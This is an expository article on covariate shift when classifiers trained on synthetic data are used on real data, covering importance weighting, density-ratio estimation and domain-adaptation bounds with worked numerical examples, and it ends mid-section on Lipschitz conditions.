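# Covariate shift between synthetic training data and real data, and why classifiers lose accuracy

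## What covariate shift is and which assumption it breaks

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a machine-learning model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) Training on synthetic data is a common cause. For example, a developer might render street scenes in a game engine, or have a language model write customer complaints, then train a classifier on them and run it on real streets or real complaints. The classifier often does worse on the real data than it did in testing.

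### The identical-distribution assumption

A supervised classifier is a function that takes an input x (a photograph, a scan, a paragraph) and returns a label y from a fixed list. A training algorithm picks the function by fitting it to a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels. Developers hold back a second labelled collection, the test set, to check the classifier on examples not used in the fitting. They want the classifier to have a low risk, which is the expected loss on a new example from the population where it will be used. If the loss is one for a mistake and zero for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate. Developers can't observe the risk directly, so they use the average loss on the training set, the empirical risk, as a substitute, and training mostly consists of reducing it.

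The substitution rests on the assumption that all examples, in training and in deployment, are drawn independently from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia illustrate this with playing cards. Drawing a card, putting it back and reshuffling before the next draw satisfies the assumption. Keeping the card out makes the draws dependent. Swapping in a different deck before the test would break the "identically distributed" part, which is the part that covariate shift breaks.

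Under the i.i.d. assumption, the test error of a fixed classifier is an average of n independent zero-or-one outcomes, so its standard deviation is at most √(0.25/n). *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that about 2,500 test examples bring one standard deviation down to 0.01, and 10,000 give roughly 95% confidence that the measured error is within 0.01 of the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at every sample size and not only in the limit, raises the requirement to about 15,000.

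Training error needs more care, because the algorithm chose the classifier for doing well on the training examples. A lookup table that memorises the training set has zero training error and is useless on new examples. The standard answer is to bound the error of every candidate function at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one candidate's measured error on n training examples is too low by t or more is below exp(−2nt²). With m candidates, the chance that any of their measured errors is too low by that much is below m·exp(−2nt²). For a thousand candidates, t = 0.01 and 95% confidence, n must be about 50,000. With at least that many examples, a low training error predicts a low deployment error whichever candidate the algorithm picks.

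A neural network can represent infinitely many candidate classifiers, and generalization bounds of this kind are far too loose to explain how well such networks perform in practice, so practitioners rely on test sets. But both the bounds and the test sets relate a sample only to the population it came from. A larger test set of synthetic images therefore gives a more precise estimate only of the error on synthetic images.

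### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) describes how common each input is, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. The training data come from the source distribution, and the data the classifier is used on in deployment come from the target distribution.

Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that trains on photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The label "cat" still applies to a drawn cat, but the training set contained no images like it. Label shift changes the class frequencies, P(y), but not the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y). For example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the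 same symptoms as in summer. Concept shift changes P(y|x) itself. Americans' names for soft drinks vary by region, so a classifier that names drinks would need to label the same picture "soda" in one state and "pop" in another.

Papers differ in what they call concept shift or concept drift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) repeats a popular taxonomy in which concept shift requires the distribution of either the inputs or the classes to stay the same. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, use "concept drift" for a change in both P(x) and P(y|x). For synthetic data, a broad definition that covers any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes, is the practical one because a generator almost always changes P(x).

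Adapting a classifier from source to target data requires some assumption about how the two are related. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but every label flips, so that all cats are now dogs. The unlabelled target data would look exactly as before, so no method could use it to detect the change or correct for it. Covariate shift is comparatively easy to handle because what a classifier learns from the training labels about a given input still holds in the target data.

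### Two regions, one classifier

Suppose that every input falls into one of two regions. In region A, say photographs taken in daylight, a classifier gets 2% of inputs wrong. In region B, photographs taken at night, it gets 30% wrong. The source is 90% A and 10% B, and the target is 20% A and 80% B. The overall error is then

- source: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%
- target: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%

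The classifier and the correct label of every photograph are the same in both lines. A test set from the source would show 4.8% error however large it was. The error rises by 19.6 percentage points because 70% of the probability moved from A to B, where the error is 28 points higher (0.70 × 28 = 19.6). If the classifier had the same error in both regions, the shift would not have reduced its accuracy.

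Bayram and Ahmed divide inputs into two regions, one where the training data is denser than the test data and one where it is less dense. They trained five standard classifiers on 20,000 points from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifted, stretched or rotated the distribution for testing while keeping the labelling rule fixed. The classifiers were biased towards the region where training points were dense.

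One possible reason a classifier is so much worse in region B is that B is hard to classify. If night photographs are ambiguous, even a Bayes-optimal classifier, which always returns the most probable label, will make mistakes there, and no training data can help. *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that covariate shift can also cause avoidable errors in any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal. With synthetic training data, these avoidable errors have three usual causes.

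**The model is too simple.** A model that cannot fit the true relation everywhere will fit it best where training data is dense. In one of Bayram and Ahmed's experiments, the true boundary between the classes was a line with a bend in it, but logistic regression can only draw a straight line, and the one it learned suited the training data. When the inputs moved three standard deviations sideways, to where the true boundary runs flat, logistic regression lost 8.72% of its accuracy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can follow a bend, lost 0.11%. Bayram and Ahmed attribute the weakness of logistic regression to overfitting, but a straight line fitted to 20,000 points has little room to overfit, so the bend seems the likelier reason. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) reports the converse case, in which the true relation was itself a logistic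 regression and moving the inputs had only a minor effect on test error. The classical remedy for a model that is too simple, or misspecified, is to weight each training example by the density ratio, which is how much more common that input is in the target than in the source.

If region B appeared in the target data but not in the source data, the training error would not constrain the classifier's predictions there, and there would be no examples from that region to reweight.

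**A model can rely on a cue that holds only in the source data.** *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that added game-engine images to the training data for a roadside detector. The detector did well on test images from the same engine, but "inside a real car it was a disaster". The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned that texture. The book gives no company name or figures, so the story only illustrates the mechanism. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in generated and edited images, where a model can learn artefacts of the synthesis, so more data may not improve accuracy.

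These causes overlap. The roadside detector had also never met any other roadside texture, so one could equally file it under missing coverage.

### Where synthetic data comes from

Simulators are the oldest of the three sources of synthetic data that matter for classifiers. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) defines a simulator as a program that encodes how a system behaves, including its randomness, and runs it to produce data. Simulators produce images with computer graphics. For example, CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, uses a commercial game engine to render roads, cars and buildings, and because the program places every object, it can label them automatically. But simulators oversimplify, and tend to leave out changes of light, sensor noise and delays, and rare events.

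Image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture. Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, used the class names of ImageNet, a benchmark of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, as prompts. They labelled each picture with the class name from its prompt.

The method is similar with language models. *ProGen* (2022) describes the basic version as choosing a class uniformly at random, putting a description of that class into a prompt, and having the language model write a matching text.

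The most commonly given reason for training on synthetic data is cost. Davidson and Seguin (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, call human annotation prohibitively expensive, slow and prone to error. Another reason is privacy. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a classifier for Portuguese legal communications that trained mostly on synthetic text because labelled communications were scarce and partly protected. Developers also generate examples to fill up rare classes, and use simulators to produce situations that would be dangerous to stage. Some developers mix synthetic and real examples, but training only on synthetic examples shows most clearly how much accuracy a classifier loses to the shift.

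### Why strict covariate shift is an idealisation

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) models synthetic training as pure covariate shift, in which synthetic and real inputs have different distributions but share the same P(y|x). This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but actual generators satisfy it only roughly because they can also get the labels wrong.

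Researchers disagree about how often generated images fail to match the labels in their prompts. *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) treats generated images as labeled accurately enough by their prompts to help correct mistakes in real datasets. But Sariyildiz and colleagues found that the prompt "papillon" produced butterflies, while the ImageNet class is a breed of dog, and that some images generated with a specified background didn't contain the object. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) observes that ImageNet's "whiskey jug" is a particular kind of clay jar with a distinctive label, while the generator draws whiskey jugs in general. A prompt may therefore be a reliable label for most classes but a bad one for a few, which an average over classes would hide.

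Text has the same problem, mainly on harder tasks. *ZeroGen* (2022) reports noisy examples in machine-written data for question answering and for inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and more of them when the sampling is more varied. This creates a trade-off, because variety also improves coverage. In *Generating Training Data with Language Models* (2022), a classifier got slightly worse when the generated set grew to 10,000 examples, probably because the extra texts had less reliable labels. As precautions, *Narrow Decision Models* uses code to set the labels from a structured specification before any text is generated, and statistical tests to check that surface features such as length cannot predict a label on their own.

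Even when the synthetic texts are flawless, P(y|x) can be wrong if the class frequencies differ from those in real data. Suppose a message's wording is twice as likely in spam as in ordinary mail. In a training set that is half spam, the message has a 2/3 probability of being spam. In an inbox where one message in ten is spam, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. Drawing classes with equal probability therefore changes the correct class probabilities for ambiguous inputs.

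Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on which inputs are recorded. Suppose that 40% of coughing children and 10% of coughing adults have flu, and that the share of children among a clinic's coughing patients falls from one-half to one-fifth. If the record includes age, this is pure covariate shift. If the record contains only the cough, the probability of flu given a cough falls from 25% to 16%, which is concept shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* examines the general effect, in which losing information about the inputs can destroy the covariate-shift property.

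Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, offers a way to measure the two parts separately. Pool two datasets and let Z record which one each example came from. Then

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. I(Z; X) measures the difference in inputs. To estimate I(Z; Y|X), Oda trains one classifier to guess Z from the input alone and another to guess it from input and label together, and takes the difference in their losses. Under pure covariate shift this quantity is exactly zero, however severe the shift, and Oda uses it to audit synthetic-data generators that ordinary quality checks pass. It has a blind spot, though. The total cannot exceed ln 2, so when the inputs alone give away the dataset, the label has almost nothing left to add, and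 a reading near zero settles nothing. Rendered and real pictures are often easy to tell apart, which puts many synthetic datasets close to that blind spot.

### Measuring the loss

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly, or one minus the error rate. It is misleading when one class is rare, as Google warns in its machine-learning course. If 1% of cases are positive, a classifier that labels every case negative is 99% accurate. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive, such as ordinary mail sent to the spam folder. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it labels negative.

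Most classifiers give each example a score, and the user picks a threshold above which an example is labeled positive. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer positives but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. Google's *Classification* page describes AUROC as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.0, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

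AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it can fail to reflect some of the harm from covariate shift. If every score drops by the same amount on real inputs, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen on synthetic data is now too high, so the false negative rate rises.

A loss of accuracy can also be measured in two ways, in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. In the two-region example, accuracy falls from 95.2% to 75.6%, a loss of 19.6 percentage points or 20.6% of the original accuracy, while the error rate grows fivefold. Bayram and Ahmed's "degradation rate" is a relative loss, so a rate of 25% would take a classifier from 80% accuracy to 60%, a drop of 20 points.

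The two-region loss compares one classifier's performance on two distributions, while the sim-to-real gap, when measured, compares two classifiers on the same real test data, one trained on synthetic data and one on real data. Liu and David use "sim-to-real gap" for the mismatch between the simulator and the world itself. The measured gap and the two-region loss can differ widely. If the real test images are simply harder than the synthetic ones, a synthetically trained classifier will score much lower on them than on the synthetic test images, even if training on real data would have done no better.

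## Shimodaira's curve: a model too simple for its data, and reweighting as a remedy

Shimodaira (2000) set out the oldest theory of covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The theory deals with models that are too simple for their data. Later authors often reuse one of the paper's examples, fitting a straight line to data from a curve.

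Huang, Smola and colleagues give the settings in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. The true relation is y = −x + x³, plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation 0.3. The source inputs are Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The curve and the noise are the same in both, so this is pure covariate shift. The output is a number rather than a class, so the loss is squared error, but the reasoning carries over to classifiers.

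The curve falls between x = −0.58 and x = 0.58 and rises on either side. About 95% of target inputs lie on the falling stretch, while about 45% of source inputs lie where the curve rises.

### The best line for each distribution

With unlimited data, least squares gives a line with slope Cov(x, y)/Var(x). For Gaussian inputs, this equals the average steepness of the curve over those inputs (a result known as Stein's lemma). The steepness at x is 3x² − 1, and the average of x² is m² + s² for inputs with mean m and standard deviation s. So the slope of the best line is 3(m² + s²) − 1:

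- source: 3(0.25 + 0.25) − 1 = +0.5
- target: 3(0 + 0.09) − 1 = −0.73

The full equations are y = 0.5x − 0.25 for the source and y = −0.73x for the target. More source data doesn't help, because it only brings the fitted slope closer to +0.5, and the target slope is negative.

On target data, the source line has a mean squared error of 0.293, of which 0.09 is noise that no model could remove. The best line has an error of 0.094. Even a model that always predicts zero does better than the source line, with an error of 0.142.

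On the source data, though, the source line has an error of 0.465. Its error falls on the target data because the target inputs lie on a straighter part of the curve. A developer who compared the line's scores on the two distributions would conclude that the shift had done no harm. The harm is visible only when the source line is compared with a line fitted to target data, which is the kind of comparison used to measure the sim-to-real gap.

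### Weighting each example by the density ratio

Shimodaira's remedy is to make the source data count as if they came from the target. Write p(x) for the source density of inputs, q(x) for the target density, and ℓ(x) for a model's expected loss at input x. Under covariate shift ℓ(x) is the same function in both places, because it depends only on the model and on P(y|x). Then

target risk = ∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx

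The right-hand side is an average over the source, with each example's loss multiplied by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Importance weighting means training on that weighted average. The derivation divides by p(x), so it fails if the target contains inputs that the source never produces.

In the curve example, a source point at x = 0 gets a weight of 2.75, a point at x = 0.5 gets 0.42, and a point at x = 1 gets 0.01. Points on the rising part of the curve therefore have little effect on the fitted line. With unlimited source data, the weighted line has a slope of exactly −0.73.

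In the example of daytime and night photographs, each weight is the target share divided by the source share: 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for a daytime photograph and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for a night one. The weighted error on source photographs is then

0.9 × 0.22 × 2% + 0.1 × 8 × 30% = 24.4%

This matches the target error worked out earlier, but computing it this way requires no labelled target photographs. Weights can therefore correct a test score as well as a training objective.

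### Bias against variance

The weights make the results noisier. If each example contributes a value with variance v, a weighted average has variance v·Σw²/(Σw)², the same as a plain average over (Σw)²/Σw² examples. That number is the effective sample size. Of 1,000 source photographs, 900 have a weight of 0.22 and the 100 night photographs have a weight of 8. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 6,444, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/6,444, or about 155. Most of the information comes from the night photographs.

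Reweighting reduces bias but increases variance. It corrects unweighted training's consistent tendency to fit the wrong line, but the fitted line then varies more from one training sample to the next. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Kanamori and Shimodaira show that full weighting cancels the bias in the limit of large samples but is suboptimal for the finite samples used in practice.

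Shimodaira's compromise is to weight each example by the ratio raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 every example counts equally, and at λ = 1 the weighting is complete. For the curve, the effect of λ can be worked out exactly:

| λ | Slope with unlimited data | Target error with unlimited data | Effective examples per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0.293 | 100 |
| 0.5 | −0.55 | 0.097 | 61 |
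| 1 | −0.73 | 0.094 | 42 |

Half-strength weighting removes almost all of the excess error and keeps nearly 50% more effective examples than full weighting. The curve is an easy case because no weight exceeds 3.7. For the photographs, λ = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 155 to 500, but the night photographs then carry only 40% of the total weight, although they make up 80% of the target.

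A developer can't pick λ by the ordinary error on held-out source data, because that error tends to be lowest at λ = 0. To choose λ, Shimodaira derived an information criterion that estimates the expected loss on the target for each choice of weights. *LSIC HOME PAGE*, the download page for least-squares programs that use the method, dates their first version to December 1997, before the paper came out.

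Huang and colleagues tried the example with 100 training and 100 test points. The unweighted line predicted the test data very poorly. Over 100 trials, their method of estimating the weights from unlabelled target inputs did better than both Shimodaira's criterion and the exact density ratio. Estimated weights can beat the true ones because they can compensate for chance variation in the particular sample drawn, whereas the true ratio is correct only on average over all possible samples.

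They then trained on biased selections from real datasets. From a set of 699 breast-cancer cases, they kept a case with probability 0.2 if a chosen feature had a value of 5 or less, and 0.8 otherwise. Weighting reduced the error of a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Across 23 benchmark experiments, their weights always improved on unweighted training. But the conditions were favourable. In the breast-cancer test, the correct weights differed by at most a factor of four, and every kind of case had some chance of being kept. Data from a renderer or an image generator may not meet either condition.

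### When ordinary training is enough

Fitting a cubic instead of a line to Shimodaira's data removes the problem. With unlimited source data, the fit recovers y = −x + x³, which is correct for the target inputs and any others.

The general argument concerns maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters θ that make the observed labels most probable. Its loss on an example is −log p_θ(y|x). Tian (2024) goes through the proof in *Lecture 3*. Suppose some parameter setting θ* gives the true label probabilities. At any input x, the expected loss of another setting θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of label probabilities, which is never negative. So θ* has the lowest expected loss at every input, and changing how common the inputs are cannot make another setting better. When the model and the true relationship are both straight lines, the extra error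 on the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n source examples.

For such a correctly specified model, there is no bias for weights to remove, but they still add variance. Shimodaira showed that equal weights are optimal in this case in large samples. Ge and colleagues went further in 2023, proving that no other method can improve on ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data by more than a constant factor.

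Real classifiers fall somewhere between the line and the cubic. Odunlami and colleagues show that if the density ratio has an upper limit, unweighted training on synthetic data gives an error on real data that exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most a constant times √(ε + r). Here ε measures how far the best model in the family falls short of the truth on synthetic inputs, and r shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of synthetic examples. A flexible model makes ε small, so more synthetic data reduces the error on real data. With a rigid model like the straight line, more synthetic data does not reduce ε.

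The bound is weaker when the ratio has no upper limit. If only the average of its square over the source is finite, the square root becomes a fourth root, so an ε + r of 0.0001 limits excess error only to the order of 0.1 instead of 0.01. For large samples, the effective sample size is n divided by that same average. A few very large weights therefore weaken the guarantee for unweighted training and make weighted training less precise.

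### Deep networks that fit all their training data

Weighting reduces a model's errors on heavily weighted examples by allowing more errors on others. A deep network often has enough parameters to label every training example correctly, so this tradeoff disappears. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether weights still matter in that case.

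They had a theoretical reason to doubt reweighting. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−m), where the margin m is how far the network's score lies on the correct side of the boundary. Giving the example a weight w changes its loss to w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)), so a weight of 8 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 8, or about 2.1. But once the network has separated the classes, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins keep growing while the reduction stays at 2.1. Soudry and colleagues had proved for linear classifiers that the boundary ends up where the margin is widest, which depends on where the training points lie and not on their weights.

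Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, for 1,000 passes through the data. They used 17 different weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network called dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect on that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the claim that the weights stop mattering, because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine networks, which averages out some randomness. Even so, a weight ratio of 256 to 1 should have had an obvious effect if the weights still mattered. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to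 recognise paraphrases.

L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, as expected if growing scores make the weights fade. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, also restored some of it, though Byrd and Lipton leave the reason unclear. Dropout, which switches off random units, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that relying on L2 regularization makes the strength of the weighting depend on an unrelated setting, since nobody knows how much regularization corresponds to the correct density ratio.

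Their experiments weighted examples by class, as for label shift, rather than by input density. The margin argument applies to any fixed positive weights, so the effect of density-ratio weights should also fade, but the experiments don't test that directly.

Later work has mostly explained and narrowed the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading formally in terms of margins and the behaviour of gradient descent, and extended the explanation to weights that the model learns during training. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the theory suggests that weights can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps, because they affect the margin and the balance between source and target. Weighting may therefore still help when combined with early stopping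 or regularization, but much less than it helped the straight line. If a network already labels all 100 night photographs correctly, counting each of them eight times will improve it little, and adding more night photographs would help more.

### Estimating the ratio, and the trouble with images

The densities have been known so far, but a developer normally has to estimate their ratio from labelled source examples and some unlabelled target inputs. Huang and colleagues warn that the obvious method, estimating both densities and dividing, can turn small errors in the source density into very large weights. They add that finding the ratio doesn't require estimating both densities in full.

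Their alternative, kernel mean matching, represents each input by a long list of features and looks for weights that make the source's average features match the target's. With a rich enough set of features and unlimited data, these weights equal the density ratio exactly. With finite data, the guarantee weakens quickly as the largest ratio B grows, because the source sample enters the error bound as B²/n. For the photographs, where B = 8, 1,000 source examples count as only about 16 target examples in the bound, which is far more pessimistic than the effective sample size of 155. Bayram and Ahmed list two other popular estimators, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure and least-squares importance fitting, and name the amount of computation as the main drawback of importance weighting. Kernel mean matching compares every source example with every other, so for the 1.3 million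 photographs in ImageNet it would need a table of about 1.7 trillion entries.

A classifier can also estimate the density ratio. It is trained on the pooled inputs to tell source from target, and it outputs the probability c(x) that an input came from the target. If the two sets are of equal size, the density ratio is the odds, c(x)/(1 − c(x)). Otherwise, the odds must be multiplied by the number of source inputs over the number of target inputs. In the running example, 1,000 photographs from each distribution would include 900 source and 200 target photographs taken in daylight, so the odds for a daytime photograph are 200/900 = 0.22. For a night photograph they are 800/100 = 8. These are the correct weights, and nobody had to specify that the distributions differ in their share of daytime photographs. Oda uses the same input-only classifier to measure covariate shift.

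In a chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Ben-David uses the classifier's error rate to define a distance between source and target, which grows as the error falls. But he also argues that even under pure covariate shift, unlabelled target data cannot make adaptation reliable without further assumptions. For weighting, those assumptions are roughly that the ratio exists, isn't too large, and is simple enough to learn from the available sample.

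All of these are in doubt for synthetic images. Rendered images are often easy to tell from photographs, so a good classifier gives nearly every one of them a probability close to zero of being real. Changing that probability from 0.1% to 0.01% hardly affects the classifier's loss, so training does little to make it accurate, but the change alters the image's weight by a factor of ten. A few images can then dominate. If ten out of 10,000 rendered images each receive a thousand times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is about 40. Those ten may not be the most useful, since the classifier may have given them a higher probability of being real because of their noise or compression rather than what they depict.

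Comparing images by a short list of features instead of by their pixels makes the two sets overlap more, but it also discards information. That loss can turn covariate shift into concept shift, as with the coughing patients whose age was not recorded.

The density ratio may not exist for some generators. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders compute each picture from a fairly short list of random numbers, so Odunlami and colleagues expect their output to fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images, with real photographs lying outside it. Diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion, may spread some probability over the entire space, so it is less clear whether the ratio exists for them. In either case, they conclude that one can hardly verify that the ratio exists for a realistic image generator.

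## Inputs the training data never covers: discs, rings and generated animal pictures

Neither reweighting nor a guarantee based on the density ratio helps with real inputs that the generator never produces. Odunlami and colleagues divide synthetic training into three cases by how much of the real data the synthetic data covers. They prove what can go wrong in each case for a two-class classifier, then test the results on simple shapes and generated animal pictures.

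### Three degrees of coverage

Write S for the distribution of synthetic inputs and T for the distribution of real ones. In the running example, 20% of real photographs show daytime and 80% show night. A renderer could cover them fully, partly or not at all:

- **Full coverage.** The renderer draws both kinds of scene, in any proportions. Every set of inputs with probability zero under S then also has probability zero under T. In mathematical terms, T is absolutely continuous with respect to S (T ≪ S), and the density ratio exists.
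- **Partial coverage.** The renderer draws only daytime scenes. T then splits into a covered part with probability 0.2 and an uncovered part with probability 0.8. Lebesgue's decomposition theorem guarantees such a split for any two distributions.
- **No coverage.** The renderer draws only scenes at dusk. Some set of inputs then has probability one under T and zero under S, which makes the two distributions mutually singular (T ⊥ S).

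Suppose the synthetic data contains only daytime scenes, which make up 20% of real photographs, and the classifier gets 2% of daytime scenes wrong. The other 80% of real photographs are taken at night. If e is the classifier's error at night, its error on real photographs is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × e. The synthetic data does not constrain e, so the real error could be anything from 0.4% to 80.4%, while the error on a synthetic test set would still be 2%.

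### Full coverage: the disc and the ring

The short proof of Odunlami and colleagues' guarantee for a density ratio that never exceeds some number C uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's. The average divergence over real inputs is at most C times the average over synthetic ones, because no input is more than C times as common in the real data as in the synthetic data. The classifier's excess error (its error beyond that of the best possible classifier) is at most the square root of twice the average over real inputs. A largest ratio of 8, as for the night photographs, therefore weakens the guarantee by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, but doesn't change the rate at which the guarantee improves as the training set grows.

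Odunlami and colleagues spread synthetic points evenly over a disc and real points evenly over a ring inside it. In both, higher points were more likely to belong to class 1. They trained small networks on each kind of data, with 100 random seeds, and tested them on real points. The median error fell at a similar rate for both. With small training sets, though, the networks trained on synthetic data varied much more from run to run, because a small sample from the disc may include few points on the ring. Odunlami and colleagues therefore recommend much larger training sets when the data is synthetic.

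### A bound that needs no density ratio

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for any degree of coverage. Let H be a family of classifiers, and take m unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½d + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m] + λ

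A synthetic test set estimates the source error. The divergence d measures how much the source and target inputs differ, as far as classifiers in the family H can detect. Half of d is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on the source sample and how often it disagrees on the target sample. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating d from samples, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility. The classifier h* has the smallest sum of source and target error in H, and λ is that sum. It is large when no single classifier in H does well on both distributions.

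The proof compares h with h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

If two classifiers agree on every daytime photograph and disagree on every night one, they disagree on 10% of the source and 80% of the target, so ½d can be 0.70, the difference between the two. The error in that example rose by only 0.196. The estimate of ½d is 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate of a classifier that tells source from target on an equal mix. Guessing "source" for daytime and "target" for night is wrong 15% of the time, so the estimate is also 0.70.

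The bound is usually too loose to predict an error rate. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers on 1,600 words and word pairs, which have a VC dimension v of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each kind. The divergence was still useful for comparing sources. When the target was clothing reviews, classifiers made more errors if they were trained on product types with a larger divergence from clothing.

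Developers can also use the bound to decide what to change. Alkhalifah, Wang and Ovcharenko (2021), in *MLReal*, aimed to reduce the divergence between simulated and real seismic recordings by mixing features of each into the other. Their transformation loses absolute timing, so they restrict it to tasks that don't need exact times or where the times can be corrected afterwards. For other tasks, reducing d this way could increase λ, because no classifier could do well on either kind of recording without the timing.

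### Close together without overlapping

The bound does not assume covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even with this assumption, a small divergence is not sufficient without a condition on λ.

Their argument uses points on a line. In a version with round numbers, 500 synthetic inputs lie at 0.001, 0.003, ..., 0.999, all with label 0, and 500 real inputs lie at 0, 0.002, ..., 0.998, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input has two different labels. The family H consists of thresholds, which label everything to the left of a cut-off 1 and everything else 0. A cut-off at 0 makes no errors on the synthetic inputs but mislabels every real one.

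Here ½d is 0.002, because any stretch of the line contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. But λ is 0.998, because moving the cut-off to the right corrects the real points one at a time, and each correction after the first also misclassifies a synthetic point. The source error is zero, so the terms (leaving out the sampling term) add up to exactly 1, which is the true target error.

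No algorithm can guarantee a low error on real inputs that the training data never covers. Suppose the real inputs either all have label 1 or all have label 0. The labelled synthetic inputs and the unlabelled real ones look the same in both cases, and covariate shift holds in both. Any classifier's error rates on the real inputs in the two cases add up to 1. So for any algorithm and any sample sizes, the error is at least 50% with probability at least one-half in at least one of the cases.

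A similar construction shows that assuming covariate shift and a small λ is not enough either. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, even without covariate shift. Importance weighting is not reliable either. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with indistinguishable training data, where importance weighting cuts the error from 100% to zero in one task and raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

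Odunlami and colleagues prove a related result for flexible families such as neural networks. It concerns a function that gives the most probable label on every covered input and the least probable label on every uncovered one. If the family can approximate this function to within ε, it contains a classifier whose synthetic error is within ε of the best possible and whose error on the uncovered real inputs is within ε of the worst possible. Even an infinite amount of synthetic data could not distinguish the function from an ideal classifier, because the two differ only on inputs that have probability zero under S. If the synthetic data covers none of the real inputs and each input fully determines its label, the real error can come arbitrarily close to 100%. A more flexible model solved the problem for Shimodaira's curve, but on uncovered inputs flexibility makes the worst case possible.

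This holds even if the distributions are very close in Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. On the line, moving each synthetic point by 0.001 turns S into T, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. Packing the points more tightly can make this distance arbitrarily small without making the two sets overlap.

### Limiting how fast the label can change

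In these constructions, labels flip over tiny distances, which a Lipschitz condition rules out. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r changes its value by at most L × r. Odunlami and colleagues apply this limit to both the classifier's score, whose sign decides the predicted label, and the log-odds of the true label probabilities.

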